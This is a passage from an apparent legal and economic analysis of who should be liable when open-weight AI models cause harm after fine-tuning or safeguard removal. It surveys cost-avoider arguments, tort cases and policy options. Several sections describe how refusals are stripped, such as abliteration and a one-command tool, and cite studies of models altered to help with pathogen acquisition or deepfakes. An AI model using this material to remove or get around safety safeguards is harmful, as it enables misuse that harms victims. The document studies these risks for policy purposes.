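Williams and colleagues are reluctant to regulate modifiers directly because regulators would have trouble supervising thousands of small firms, and the cost of compliance would fall hardest on start-ups. The number of modifiers is a weaker objection to liability, since a court deals only with those whose models have allegedly hurt someone. However, they also point out that liability is difficult because an injured person usually knows much less about the model than the company that changed it.

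### The hospital firm

The developer's filter can't protect the hospital firm's patient because the firm needs a model that knows about medicine. Filtering prevents almost none of this kind of harm, so it is not the cheaper precaution no matter how many modifiers there are.

The developer could instead try to make its refusals survive fine-tuning, but the methods researchers have tested are unreliable and tend to make the model worse. If such a method made the model worth $3,000 less to each of 1,000 modifiers, they would lose $3 million in total. If they all ran tests instead, they would spend $2 million and probably catch more of the damage.

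Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, use a similar medical example to show why people disagree about the cheapest cost avoider. In it, a user relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company that deployed it could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. They add that measures early in the supply chain tend to be blunter, because a developer can't see how people will use the model. A model trained to be more cautious about every medical question would also be more cautious with nurses, students and novelists.

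The developer can still measure which training settings damage the refusals, and publish the results with a good set of safety examples, more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose this costs $50,000 and saves each modifier $500 of trial and error. The savings exceed the cost once there are more than 100 modifiers, and 1,000 modifiers would save $500,000 in total. Williams and colleagues recommend something close to this, including warnings about risky modifications and suggested tests for the modified model.

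So both parties should take care. The firm should test its own model on medical requests, and the developer should tell modifiers what it knows about how the safeguards fail. The firm would have little excuse for ignoring a clear warning. If the developer found a serious weakness and didn't disclose it, every modifier would have to discover it separately.

### What happens if only the modifier has to be safe

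*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) uses formal models to study a related problem. A developer and a modifier first agree how to split the revenue from a product. The developer then brings the AI model up to some level of performance, and the modifier improves it further. Each pays for its own work, and in the paper's main examples each further improvement costs more than the one before.

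They find that the two usually share the revenue even when one has much higher costs, because each gains from giving the other a reason to contribute. When there are many modifiers, some contribute, some free-ride by selling the model without improving it, and some stay out of the market.

This model covers performance, not harm or liability, but its assumption about rising costs matters for Calabresi's test. Suppose that improving a model's safety by an amount x costs x² for either party. An improvement of 1 then costs 1 if one party makes it alone, but only 0.5 in total if each party makes half, at 0.25 each. The cheapest arrangement is therefore to divide the work, and neither party is the cheapest avoider of the whole harm.

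Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, then added safety rules. In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level s. The developer brings safety up to x and receives a share d of the revenue, and the modifier raises safety from x to s. Their gains are

developer: d × s − x²

modifier: (1 − d) × s − (s − x)².

A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the modifier's product or both. The table gives the results when the parties split the revenue equally, using the minimum levels from the paper's examples.

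| Rule | Developer adds | Modifier adds | Final safety | Developer's gain | Modifier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Modifier must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and modifier must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum safety level of 0.49 would slightly lower the product's final safety, which would have reached 0.50 without any rule. Once the developer knows that the modifier must reach 0.49 anyway, the developer does better by spending nothing on safety. The modifier then does all the safety work, makes almost no profit and stops at the minimum. Under the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would cut final safety by about a quarter.

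This can't happen if the minimum is at least as high as the safety level without a rule. When the regulator sets suitable minimums for both parties, safety doubles and both earn more. Each party would like to promise extra effort in return for the other's, and the rule makes that promise believable. Without the rule, the modifier would do better by breaking its promise after the developer has spent its money.

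For this simple version of the model, Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever the developer and modifier share revenue, some weak safety minimum imposed only on the modifier will lower safety. They found the same effect in computer simulations where the parties also invest in performance. The result seems fairly robust within the model, but the model makes the strong assumptions that customers pay more for a safer product, everyone obeys the minimum, and the developer receives part of the modifier's revenue.

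That last assumption doesn't fit a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from the hospital firm. Such a developer has no revenue-based reason to invest in safety, so making modifiers liable can't remove one. The model fits hosted fine-tuning much better, because hosts earn fees from their customers' finished models, as *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes. A host could spend less on safety if it knew that only the hospital firm would be liable for the harm.

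The models also use fixed minimums, whereas court damages rise with the harm, so their exact results don't apply to liability. The results still support the worry that if courts hold only the modifier responsible, the developer will stop doing things it could do cheaply.

### The anonymous uploader

The anonymous uploader could clearly have avoided the harm at a lower direct cost than the developer, who would have needed a safeguard that nobody could remove. But the comparison must also include the benefits people would lose if nobody could remove safeguards.

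Some of those benefits are real. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) lists legitimate uses for models that don't refuse requests, including psychology research, security testing, checking models for bias and writing fiction with violent or adult themes. Ordinary users may also want fewer pointless refusals. Curl and Rozenshtein cite XSTest, a set of tests on which models sometimes refused clearly safe requests that only mentioned a sensitive subject.

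There is also a political reason to let people modify models. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that methods for making models safe can also suppress information, and that leaving material out of pre-training has an especially deep effect. For example, a government could make developers leave out a massacre it wants forgotten. Modifiers could put that history back, but only if doing so were legal and technically possible.

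Most of these benefits don't require anyone to publish a copy that will answer everything. A researcher can strip the safeguards from a private copy and share it with colleagues. A company that makes software for novelists can train a model to write violent scenes but still refuse to help with a real break-in. Independent researchers who lack the equipment or skill to modify a model themselves would probably lose the most without published copies.

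As a rough comparison, suppose 10,000 people download the uploader's copy and each gains $5 from having fewer refusals. The total benefit is about $50,000. If one of them uses the copy to cause $1 million of damage that they couldn't otherwise have caused, the harm is twenty times the benefit. The benefit would exceed the harm if fewer than about one in 200,000 downloaders did this, or if each person gained more than $100.

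The argument here depends heavily on the words "couldn't otherwise have caused". *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 original repositories of models with their safeguards removed, and 8,164 redistributed copies. If this uploader had done nothing, the intruder could perhaps have used another copy. But every uploader could make the same excuse, even though together they are the reason so many copies exist. The excuse is also weaker for whoever first removes the safeguards from a new and more capable model.

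There may not be many people to deter. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* describes an earlier survey in which the most active 5 percent of producers accounted for 60 percent of the models identified. In the cost comparison, then, N is the fairly small number of people who make and publish these models, not the much larger number who download them.

Removing refusals can also have side effects that the uploader is best placed to check. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested abliteration, a common way of editing refusals out of a model's weights, on Gemma and Qwen models. The original and altered models made 21,600 predictions about whether shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall. The altered Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Neither showed any skill at picking shares. Both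 also used fewer hedging words when they criticised their own reasoning.

Someone who downloads an altered model to avoid pointless refusals might not expect it to be more optimistic about everything else. The uploader could at least warn people that this may happen.

The intruder who used the model to break into a network is an even cheaper avoider than the uploader, since society loses nothing when people don't commit crimes. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that for intentional misuse, the end user may be the cheapest cost avoider. That doesn't excuse the uploader, who made the misuse easier and could also have prevented it at little cost. A court should therefore compare the intruder, the uploader and the developer, and of the three, the developer is the least cheap avoider.

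### The biology company

Filtering is most likely to make the developer the cheaper party when the danger comes from specialist knowledge. The developer pays for filtering once, and it protects each copy of the model until someone puts the knowledge back into that copy.

How well it protects them depends on whether people can get the right data. The computing needed to restore the knowledge costs less than $100 for the small models researchers have tested, so it stops hardly anyone, but data could be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues report that the data sets and tests they used to study dangerous knowledge had cost over $200,000 to create. They suggest that collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work, but acknowledge that little is known about how the effort spent on such data affects the result.

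A filter might therefore raise the cost of a dangerous model from almost nothing to tens of thousands of dollars for an outsider with no data. But the biology company already has the data, so once it has trained its model, the filter prevents almost none of the harm that could come from that version.

A developer could hardly plan for every way others might improve its model after release. Williams and colleagues describe research on ways to improve a model after its original training. Most of these methods raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A developer that tried to allow for every such improvement would have to treat its model as far more dangerous than it was on release.

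The company, on the other hand, can control who gets its version. Suppose it could spend $50,000 a year on security and reduce the yearly chance of a leak from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If one leak in 100 led to a disaster costing $1 billion, the security would prevent $150,000 of expected harm a year, three times its cost, so Hand's formula would easily justify it. Keeping the weights private would cost the company little else, because it made the model for its own scientists.

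The developer is the cheaper avoider of harm that people could do with the original model, because it can filter the training data, and the company is the cheaper avoider of harm from the version it made. This holds only if the developer did filter the data. If the original model already contained most of the virology, the company's fine-tuning added little, and the developer could have protected every copy by filtering for $100,000.

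A court would still have to ask whether filtering was worth it. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of virology knowledge, which could help one person make a weapon and another speed up vaccine research. Better methods could also change the answer. Glarou and Jaggi found that as their models grew, actively suppressing a subject during training produced more resistance for the same loss of general performance. But no method yet tested would stop a company that has the right data and a reason to use it.

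### Keeping the weights private

A developer's surest precaution is to withhold the weights, which prevents all of these modifications outside its control. It can still offer hosted fine-tuning, with the checks that hosting allows. The cost of withholding the weights is everything that people would have done with them. People sometimes overlook this cost because the developer only has to refrain from doing something.

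Open-weight models spread power, help outside researchers and reduce the damage from any single failure, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that they let other people reproduce research. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains that open models and reusable tools can make it cheaper for a company to evaluate a model and adapt it to its own product. The hospital firm might also want the weights so that patients' questions never leave its own computers.

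Suppose open weights are worth $5,000 a year more than a hosted service to each of 1,000 modifiers. Withholding the weights would then cost $5 million a year. Even if withholding them prevented all the harm, that cost would exceed the lowest total in every row of the earlier table. So for ordinary harms, it is usually better to release the model and have the developer, the modifiers or both take care.

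Extreme harms can change this. If there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use the weights to cause a $100 billion disaster, releasing them adds $10 million a year in expected harm. If filtering and testing can't reduce that risk much, withholding the weights is worth the $5 million it costs. If the chance is one in a million, the expected harm is only $100,000 and the developer should release them. Nobody can say with much confidence which probability is closer to the truth, and that is a serious problem for anyone who wants a court to decide.

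How much harm a developer prevents by withholding a model also depends on what other developers release. The *Singapore Consensus* says that open models trail the best private ones by only several months. If an equally capable open model already exists, withholding another one prevents very little. If one will appear in six months, withholding prevents only six months of danger, but modifiers also lose only six months of benefit, since they can then use the other model. The short delay therefore doesn't by itself make withholding a bad choice. It does suggest that a developer whose model is well ahead of every open one should consider waiting to release the weights, and that the reason to wait will weaken as others catch up.

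Liability can push developers to restrict modifications too much. Williams and colleagues warn that if developers have a strong incentive to ban modifications, society may lose more from the useful work this stops than it gains from the misuse this prevents. Suppose a developer gave its model away to 1,000 modifiers and had to pay for all the harm they caused. Even with an excellent filter, it would face $2 million in damages. It would keep the weights private instead, and the modifiers would lose $5 million a year.

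## What if the modifier cannot be found or cannot pay?

The anonymous uploader could have prevented the harm at less cost than the developer, but liability changes people's behaviour only if they expect to pay. An uploader may be impossible to identify, or may live in a country where the victim can't enforce a judgment. Other modifiers are easy to find but own too little to cover the damage. Somebody who alters a model to hurt people has already decided to accept the risk of being held liable.

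Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates not being found from not being able to pay, which economists used to treat as one problem. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If courts find only one careless uploader in ten, they could in theory make that one pay ten times the damage, so that careless uploaders on average pay for the full damage they cause. But this doesn't help if the uploader couldn't have paid even the original sum.

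### When the harm is bigger than the firm

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Such an injurer chooses the level of care that minimises

cost of care + probability of an accident × amount it would have to pay,

and that amount can't exceed what it owns.

In the Hand formula example, the hospital software firm can spend $20,000 a year on testing and repair to cut the chance of a $5 million injury from 1.2 to 0.2 percent. The table shows how much liability the firm itself avoids by taking care. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing, so it avoids the whole 1.2 percent risk of paying.

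| Firm's assets | Liability avoided, strict liability | Liability avoided, negligence | Does the firm spend the $20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $50,000 | $60,000 | Yes, under both rules |
| $1.8 million | $18,000 | $21,600 | Only under negligence |
| $500,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | No, under either rule |

Negligence does better for the middle firm, but economists disagree about how general this is. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argued that strict liability can produce more care when care costs money, as software testing does. One reason to expect this is that if an accident would bankrupt the firm anyway, the firm can't lose the money it has already spent on testing. Because accidents are so rare in this example, the effect only lowers the assets at which strict liability makes testing worthwhile from $2 million to $1.996 million.

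Liability has much less effect on the anonymous uploader. Suppose they have $30,000 in savings, their copy has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 million of damage, and a victim has a 1 percent chance of finding them. The expected harm is $100,000, but the uploader's expected payment is $30.

### Who publishes altered models

Removing safeguards used to take some technical knowledge. Since November 2025, a free program called Heretic has let people do it with a single command. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the company 10a Labs, people published about 89 new models without safeguards on Hugging Face each month before Heretic and about 338 afterwards. The number of publishers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055, of whom 61 percent had published only one such model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards.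 Heretic makes the lack of skill a much smaller obstacle.

Other people then compress these models to run on ordinary computers and post the results. Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies. One takes requests from the public, and another belongs to a student in Cyprus. The third disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data, but copies of its models still circulate.

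An injured person would sometimes know which modifier to sue. Venice.ai, for example, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2 percent of requests. But other people had posted 73 copies of that model on Hugging Face, and most of those people may be much harder to trace.

There is less evidence that modified models have caused harm than that they are available. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended models without safeguards. It used an AI model to class 411 of them as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and writing malware, but nobody checked a sample by hand. A malicious program also may never have hurt anyone. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examines the use of such models in cybercrime, starting from 17,104 candidate models on Hugging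 Face.

The clearest harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted 34,439 models on the sharing site Civitai that people had tagged as generating a "celebrity". Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Of the deepfake models the researchers examined closely, about 96 percent depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented. One person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

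Many of these models seem intended for sexual images, although the researchers couldn't count the images people made. Creating a model takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. One account had uploaded 975 of the models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one. Together, the uploaders had received only about $1,500 in tips for the models, so a victim who sued for the proceeds would recover very little.

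The developer of the original image model could do little about the faces, because the uploader supplies the photographs. It could leave sexual images out of the training data, but another modifier could add them back.

### The case for charging the developer

If the modifier cannot be found or cannot pay, the developer is often the only other party with money. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) argued that the developer should pay, at least for catastrophes. They gave 17 people one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants questioned Meta's Llama-2-70B and a copy without safeguards, and told both models that they wanted to cause harm.

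The original model almost always refused, while the altered copy nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the necessary information, though one came very close. Meta's model had cost about $5 million in computing to train, and removing its safeguards had cost $200. The experiment had no group that used only a search engine, so it doesn't show how much danger the altered model added. Gopal and colleagues thought that under the EU's draft AI Act of the time, whoever had altered and released the model would be liable for a resulting pandemic. Holding the modifier liable is the usual legal answer, but it works badly here because nobody knows who that person is.

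One proposal is to treat developers more like the owners of nuclear power plants, who pay for accidents regardless of fault. A developer that publishes its model's weights, or lets someone steal them, would pay for any foreseeable damage above a set threshold, whoever caused it. It would also have to carry insurance, with premiums that rise with the model's dangerous abilities. Lawmakers could cap the developer's total liability.

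This has an advantage over suing the uploader because the developer has to consider the cost before it releases anything. The threshold also keeps the rule from applying to ordinary accidents, but that means it would not help the hospital patient, the company whose network the intruder broke into, or a woman in a deepfake.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues against the assumption that open releases deserve special immunity because they are gifts to the public. Choi compares this immunity to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits by people they had injured. On this view, developers who release a model for free must still take due care, just as a free clinic must still sterilise its needles.

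That seems right, and it applies equally to a hobbyist who gives away an altered model. But a duty to take care is a much smaller burden than a duty to pay for everything strangers do with the model. Choi's argument refutes a developer's claim that it owes nothing, but does not support Gopal and colleagues' stricter rule.

### What if the developer gives most of the benefit away?

Ramakrishnan gives the main argument against the stricter rule. Suppose a developer publishes a model that is worth $50 million a year to the public, receives $2 million of that itself, and exposes others to $10 million of expected harm. Society gains a net $40 million a year. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $8 million a year by publishing, so it would keep the weights private. Strict liability blocks a useful release whenever the expected harm is more than the developer's own benefit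 but less than the total benefit.

Ramakrishnan thinks something like this has happened with vaccines, and expects it to be worse for foundation models because they have so many uses. A model that teaches coding very well might also teach someone who later steals from digital wallets. A developer might give its model's weights to a university, which then carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the developer pay in either case unless the developer had been careless. Insurers would also struggle to price such a wide range of misuse.

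Defenders of strict liability, including Shavell, have answered that governments should charge developers for the harm and subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would still leave the developer with a reason to block every answer that might lead to a claim, including many useful ones. That reply is weaker for open weights, because the uploader strips out the refusals anyway and making the model refuse more saves the developer little. The developer's main choices are what to filter from the training data and whether to publish, and a subsidy for publishing could affect the decision to publish. Somebody would still have to estimate what a free model is worth to everyone who uses it, which looks close to impossible.

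The objection is strongest when the harm is ordinary and the model is useful. It weakens as the possible disaster grows and when the developer profits from the release, for example because free weights draw customers to its other products.

Negligence avoids most of this problem, because a careful developer can publish without paying for all the harm that follows. A developer whose carelessness helps a criminal can still be liable. Ramakrishnan cites a Florida case in which the court held that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against its theft. Ramakrishnan also points out that if a developer publishes weights with no commercial motive, negligence applies but the special rules for defective products almost certainly don't.

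The developer's duty should be heavier, though, when modifiers can't be found or can't pay. In the earlier example, 1,000 modifiers had models that would each cause $10,000 of expected harm. If they all test their models and prevent 80 percent of that harm, a filter that removes a tenth of the remainder prevents $200,000 of harm. If liability can't make any of them test, the same filter prevents $1 million. A $500,000 filter would fail Hand's formula in the first situation and pass it in the second. The developer can't assume that somebody later will be careful when it knows many of its modifiers have no reason to be.

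### Developers can run out of money too

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better than strict liability for disasters that would bankrupt even a large developer. The example is a company worth $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of damage and can choose between three safety programmes. The table shows the company's expected cost under each, in millions of dollars, including the programme itself and any liability.

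| Programme and its cost | Chance of disaster | Strict liability | Negligence, court requires advanced | Negligence, court requires comprehensive | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (10) | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced (50) | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive (200) | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the company picks the basic programme. Under a negligence rule, it adopts the advanced programme if courts require it, as Ramakrishnan suggests. But society is best off with the comprehensive programme, and if a court correctly requires that, the company does better by ignoring the requirement and choosing the basic one. Neither rule gets the right amount of care from a company that can lose only $5 billion. Ramakrishnan accepts that liability is not enough by itself and wants regulators to check safety before a disaster happens.

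### The sites that host the models

Almost all modified models reach the public through a few websites. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman argued that the law should make a third party in this kind of position, a gatekeeper, responsible for blocking other people's wrongdoing only when certain conditions are met. Penalties on the wrongdoers must have failed, and the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to act but be able to block the wrongdoing reliably and at reasonable cost.

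Penalties on anonymous uploaders clearly fail. Civitai's record in 2024 bears on the second condition. Its rules banned suggestive pictures of real people but didn't clearly ban models made for producing them, as long as the sample images on the page were decent. Hugging Face's rules banned content published without the consent of the people it represents. Even so, when Hawkins and colleagues examined versions of Flux, a popular image model, they found that 14.5 percent of those on Hugging Face were deepfake models, compared with 35 percent on Civitai.

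Hosting sites can keep out more harmful models when they try. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making realistic images of minors.

Removing a model from a site doesn't reliably stop its use, because the site can't recall the copies and uploaders can move to another site. Still, most people use whatever is convenient. Of the applications 10a Labs studied, 43 percent mentioned Ollama, a service for downloading and running models, and 30 percent used one family of altered models, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. If Ollama dropped that family, some casual users probably wouldn't bother to look for it elsewhere, though a determined intruder would find it. 10a Labs calls the making of compressed copies the narrowest point in the supply, since three accounts make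 half of them.

The cost of checking models depends on what a site checks for. Searching for words such as "uncensored" is nearly free, but uploaders would soon stop using them. If an automatic test for missing refusals cost $20 per model, testing all 1.86 million models in the Hugging Face survey would cost about $37 million. Testing only the most downloaded 1 percent would cost about $372,000 and would cover the models most likely to do damage.

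A site that had to pay for every harmful model would probably remove too much, since it earns little from any one upload. Ramakrishnan raises the same objection about developers. It would be more reasonable to hold a site liable only if it ignores a specific complaint or skips a cheap check on a popular model. Sites could also verify the identity of anyone whose altered models pass a certain number of downloads. Researchers could still share such models under their own names, and victims would have someone to sue.

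### Licences, tracing and insurance

Developers often release their models under a licence that forbids harmful uses. A company like Venice.ai has reason to obey the licence because the developer can sue it, but an anonymous uploader can ignore a licence as easily as a damages award.

Tracing helps somewhat more. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks that developers can build into a model's weights, and methods that reconstruct a model's family tree by comparing its weights with those of other models. A site could use these tools to recognise a banned model re-uploaded under a new name. But the tools identify the model, not the person who changed it, and it is still difficult to make a watermark that is both hard to notice and hard to remove.

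Compulsory insurance suits modifiers who are easy to find but poor. If the law required the hospital firm, which has $500,000 in assets, to insure against the full $5 million injury, a fair premium would be $60,000 a year without testing and $10,000 with it. Spending $20,000 on testing would save the firm $50,000 in premiums, so it would have the same incentive to test as if it could pay for the harm itself. The patient would also receive compensation.

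This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm tests. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't. If the insurer charged the same premium whether or not the firm tested, the firm would lose even the small incentive it had before, because its own $500,000 would no longer be at risk. The insurer could ask for before-and-after test results on medical requests, which the firm should have anyway.

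Shavell also warns that these requirements can keep people with few assets from doing worthwhile work. A charity that gives away a useful medical model might be unable to afford even the $10,000 premium. Lawmakers could limit the requirement to risky uses, such as advising patients, and exempt hobbyists who fine-tune a model to write in a house style.

### Criminal penalties

The threat of prison can deter people who have no money to lose. It fits the network intruder best, since breaking into computers is already a crime, but it also fits people who knowingly make sexual deepfakes of others. Hawkins and colleagues noted that Britain had banned sharing such images before it moved to ban making them. A law that bans only sharing largely fails to cover the maker of the model.

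A general crime of removing safeguards would be much harder to justify, because it would catch researchers and novelists as well as people who mean harm. A prosecutor would have to prove what the uploader intended, but many uploaders give no explanation beyond the model's name. The police would also have to find the uploader first. They have powers that an injured person lacks, such as demanding account records from a website, but a few officers can't pursue a thousand publishers in dozens of countries. They would do better to start with the most active accounts, such as the one that uploaded 975 deepfake models.

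## How have courts treated machines whose safety guards were removed after sale?

American courts have long handled cases in which the victim couldn't sue whoever modified the product. An employee hurt at work usually can't sue the employer, because workers' compensation, a kind of compulsory insurance, replaces the lawsuit. So if an employer takes the guard off a machine and a worker loses a hand, the worker sues the manufacturer. The court then has to decide whether the maker of a safe product should pay after someone else made it dangerous.

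Ramakrishnan lists several early lawsuits over foundation models, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, but they concern chatbots that the companies ran themselves. The machine cases are a closer match for a model that somebody else has altered.

### A hole in the safety gate

The best-known decision is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), from New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. In 1965, Reed-Prentice sold a plastic moulding machine to Plastic Jewel, which used it to mould beads onto a nylon cord. A gate covered the mould, and the machine wouldn't run unless the gate was closed. But the string of beads couldn't pass through a closed gate, so Plastic Jewel cut a hole about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. In 1971, Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked there for about three weeks, severely injured his hand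 when it somehow went through the hole.

Reed-Prentice knew about the holes. Its representatives had seen them in other machines at the factory, and it had complained in a letter that Plastic Jewel was defeating the safety features. In the same letter, it refused to change the design. A jury assigned 40 percent of the liability to Reed-Prentice and the rest to Plastic Jewel, but the Court of Appeals dismissed the claim, with one judge dissenting. The court held that a manufacturer must make a product that is safe when sold, but isn't responsible if somebody later destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

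The court accepted that Robinson couldn't sue his employer, but said this was no reason to make the manufacturer pay instead. An AI developer could make the same argument against being held liable just because the anonymous uploader of a modified model can't be found.

The dissenting judge, Jacob Fuchsberg, used Hand's formula and reached the opposite result. An expert had described two changes that would have let Plastic Jewel make its beads safely. Controls that stopped the machine unless both of the operator's hands were on buttons would have cost $200, and a different kind of gate $400 to $500. The machine cost $28,000. Assuming a crushed hand costs $200,000, the controls are worth buying if they cut the chance of an injury over the machine's life by more than one in 1,000, and an open hole next to a moving mould surely adds more risk than that.

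Fuchsberg's argument about cost is stronger than the majority's. Plastic Jewel had often asked for a safer design, and Reed-Prentice was well placed to supply one. But the majority feared an unlimited duty, under which manufacturers would have to follow every product to its users and design for whatever they might do. That fear is more reasonable for AI developers than for Reed-Prentice, which had to consider only one customer and one known hole.

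The dissent also relied on "negligent entrustment", which means giving a dangerous thing to someone you have strong reason to believe will misuse it. The classic example is handing a loaded gun to a young boy. A company that hosts fine-tuning could be in this position if it has read a customer's data and knows what the customer intends. A developer that publishes weights doesn't know who will remove the refusals, though it knows that somebody will.

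### Guards that come off by design, or wear out

New York later limited the rule. In 1986, the New York Court of Appeals let a claim go ahead over a forklift with a removable overhead guard. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, explained in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1998) why the rule didn't bar this claim. The guard was easy to remove and the forklift was more useful without it, so a jury could find that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift to be used that way.

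Someone hurt by a modified model could argue that the developer did the same, since developers who publish weights expect people to change them. This argument seems weak for most models, because a developer can want people to customise a model without wanting them to remove its refusals. It is stronger if the developer's own fine-tuning instructions weaken the refusals, as Qi and colleagues found with the official recipe for Llama.

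Many people who remove safety guards do so for ordinary reasons. Plastic Jewel wanted to make beads, and workers in another New York case disabled the safety switch on a pizza dough roller to clean it while it ran. The jury found nothing wrong with the roller's design but held the manufacturer liable for not warning about the danger. Similarly, honest people have a reason to remove a model's refusals if it refuses too many harmless requests. A developer can reduce that temptation by making refusals more accurate, which also makes the model more useful.

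The closest match for accidental erosion is the New York Court of Appeals' *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014). Peter Smith, a grape farmer, owned a tractor-driven post-hole digger. A plastic shield covered some of its rotating parts, but the shield kept hitting the ground and breaking, and after about four years Smith took it off for good. He later lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, helped hold it steady. Her jacket caught on the exposed parts and the machine severed her arm.

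Smith could have fitted a new shield for $40 within half an hour. The defendants argued that he had altered a safe machine, as Plastic Jewel had. But Bowers's expert said that the shield was badly designed because it failed in normal use, and that a steel one would have lasted as long as the digger. The manufacturer knew from its own field tests that the shield sometimes touched the ground, but never tested how much contact the shield could withstand. The jury awarded $8.8 million and put 67 percent of the liability on the manufacturer, distributor and seller. The Court of Appeals upheld the result.

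Refusals that fade during harmless fine-tuning look much more like the worn-out shield than the hole in the gate. If a court agreed, a developer couldn't escape a claim just by showing that the hospital software firm had changed the model. The court would ask whether the developer could have built sturdier refusals and whether it had tested how ordinary fine-tuning affects them. The firm also has a better excuse than Smith had, because nobody can see that refusals have weakened without testing for it, while anyone could see that the shield was gone.

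### States that ask what the manufacturer could foresee

New Jersey takes a different approach. In *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984), the state's Supreme Court considered a metal-casting machine that the manufacturer had sold without a guard. The operator originally started each cycle by pressing a button, but Manuel Soler's employer added a trip wire so that each finished part started the next cycle as it fell. The employer also added a safety gate that was supposed to cut the power when open. When Soler reached in to free a jammed part, the machine started again and the mould closed on his hand.

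The trial judge dismissed the case because the employer had turned the machine into something different. The state supreme court disagreed. It held that a manufacturer can be liable even after a substantial change if it could have foreseen the change and prevented or reduced the danger. Soler's expert had testified that, when the machine was built, a gate with an automatic power cut-off was available at moderate cost. The court sent the case back for trial, so no jury had yet divided the fault.

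New Jersey would probably have let Robinson keep a verdict against Reed-Prentice, which knew exactly what its customer was doing and could have made the machine safe for $200. (Soler's machine never had a guard to remove, so the two decisions don't conflict as directly as their rules do.)

Courts in both states were working with section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential 1965 summary of American law. It makes sellers liable for a defective product that reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". The New Jersey court said a change is substantial only if it affects how dangerous the product is. Replacing a machine's starting button with an equally safe one wouldn't count, but altering the machine so that it starts by itself could. By that test, training a model to write in a house style is a substantial change if its refusals fade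 but not if they stay intact, even though the modifier does the same thing in both cases.

The Third Restatement (1998), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, words the rule for design defects differently. Whether a design is defective depends on whether a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm. On a natural reading, those risks include the risk that people will alter the product, so the main dispute is whether a better design existed.

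That dispute is much harder to win against an AI developer. Robinson, Soler and Bowers each had an expert who could describe a better device, and Robinson's could give its price. Someone suing because a modified model no longer refuses harmful requests has no proven better safeguard to point to. Even New Jersey's rule would help the developer, since it covers only dangers that the manufacturer could have prevented or reduced. A claim that the developer should have filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data has a better chance.

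The biology company's fine-tuning resembles the trip wire, because it gave the model a dangerous new function. A developer that had left virology out of its training data could argue it sold the equivalent of a properly guarded machine. New York courts would almost certainly not hold that developer liable, and New Jersey courts probably wouldn't either, since the developer couldn't have prevented the change.

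### What a warning can do

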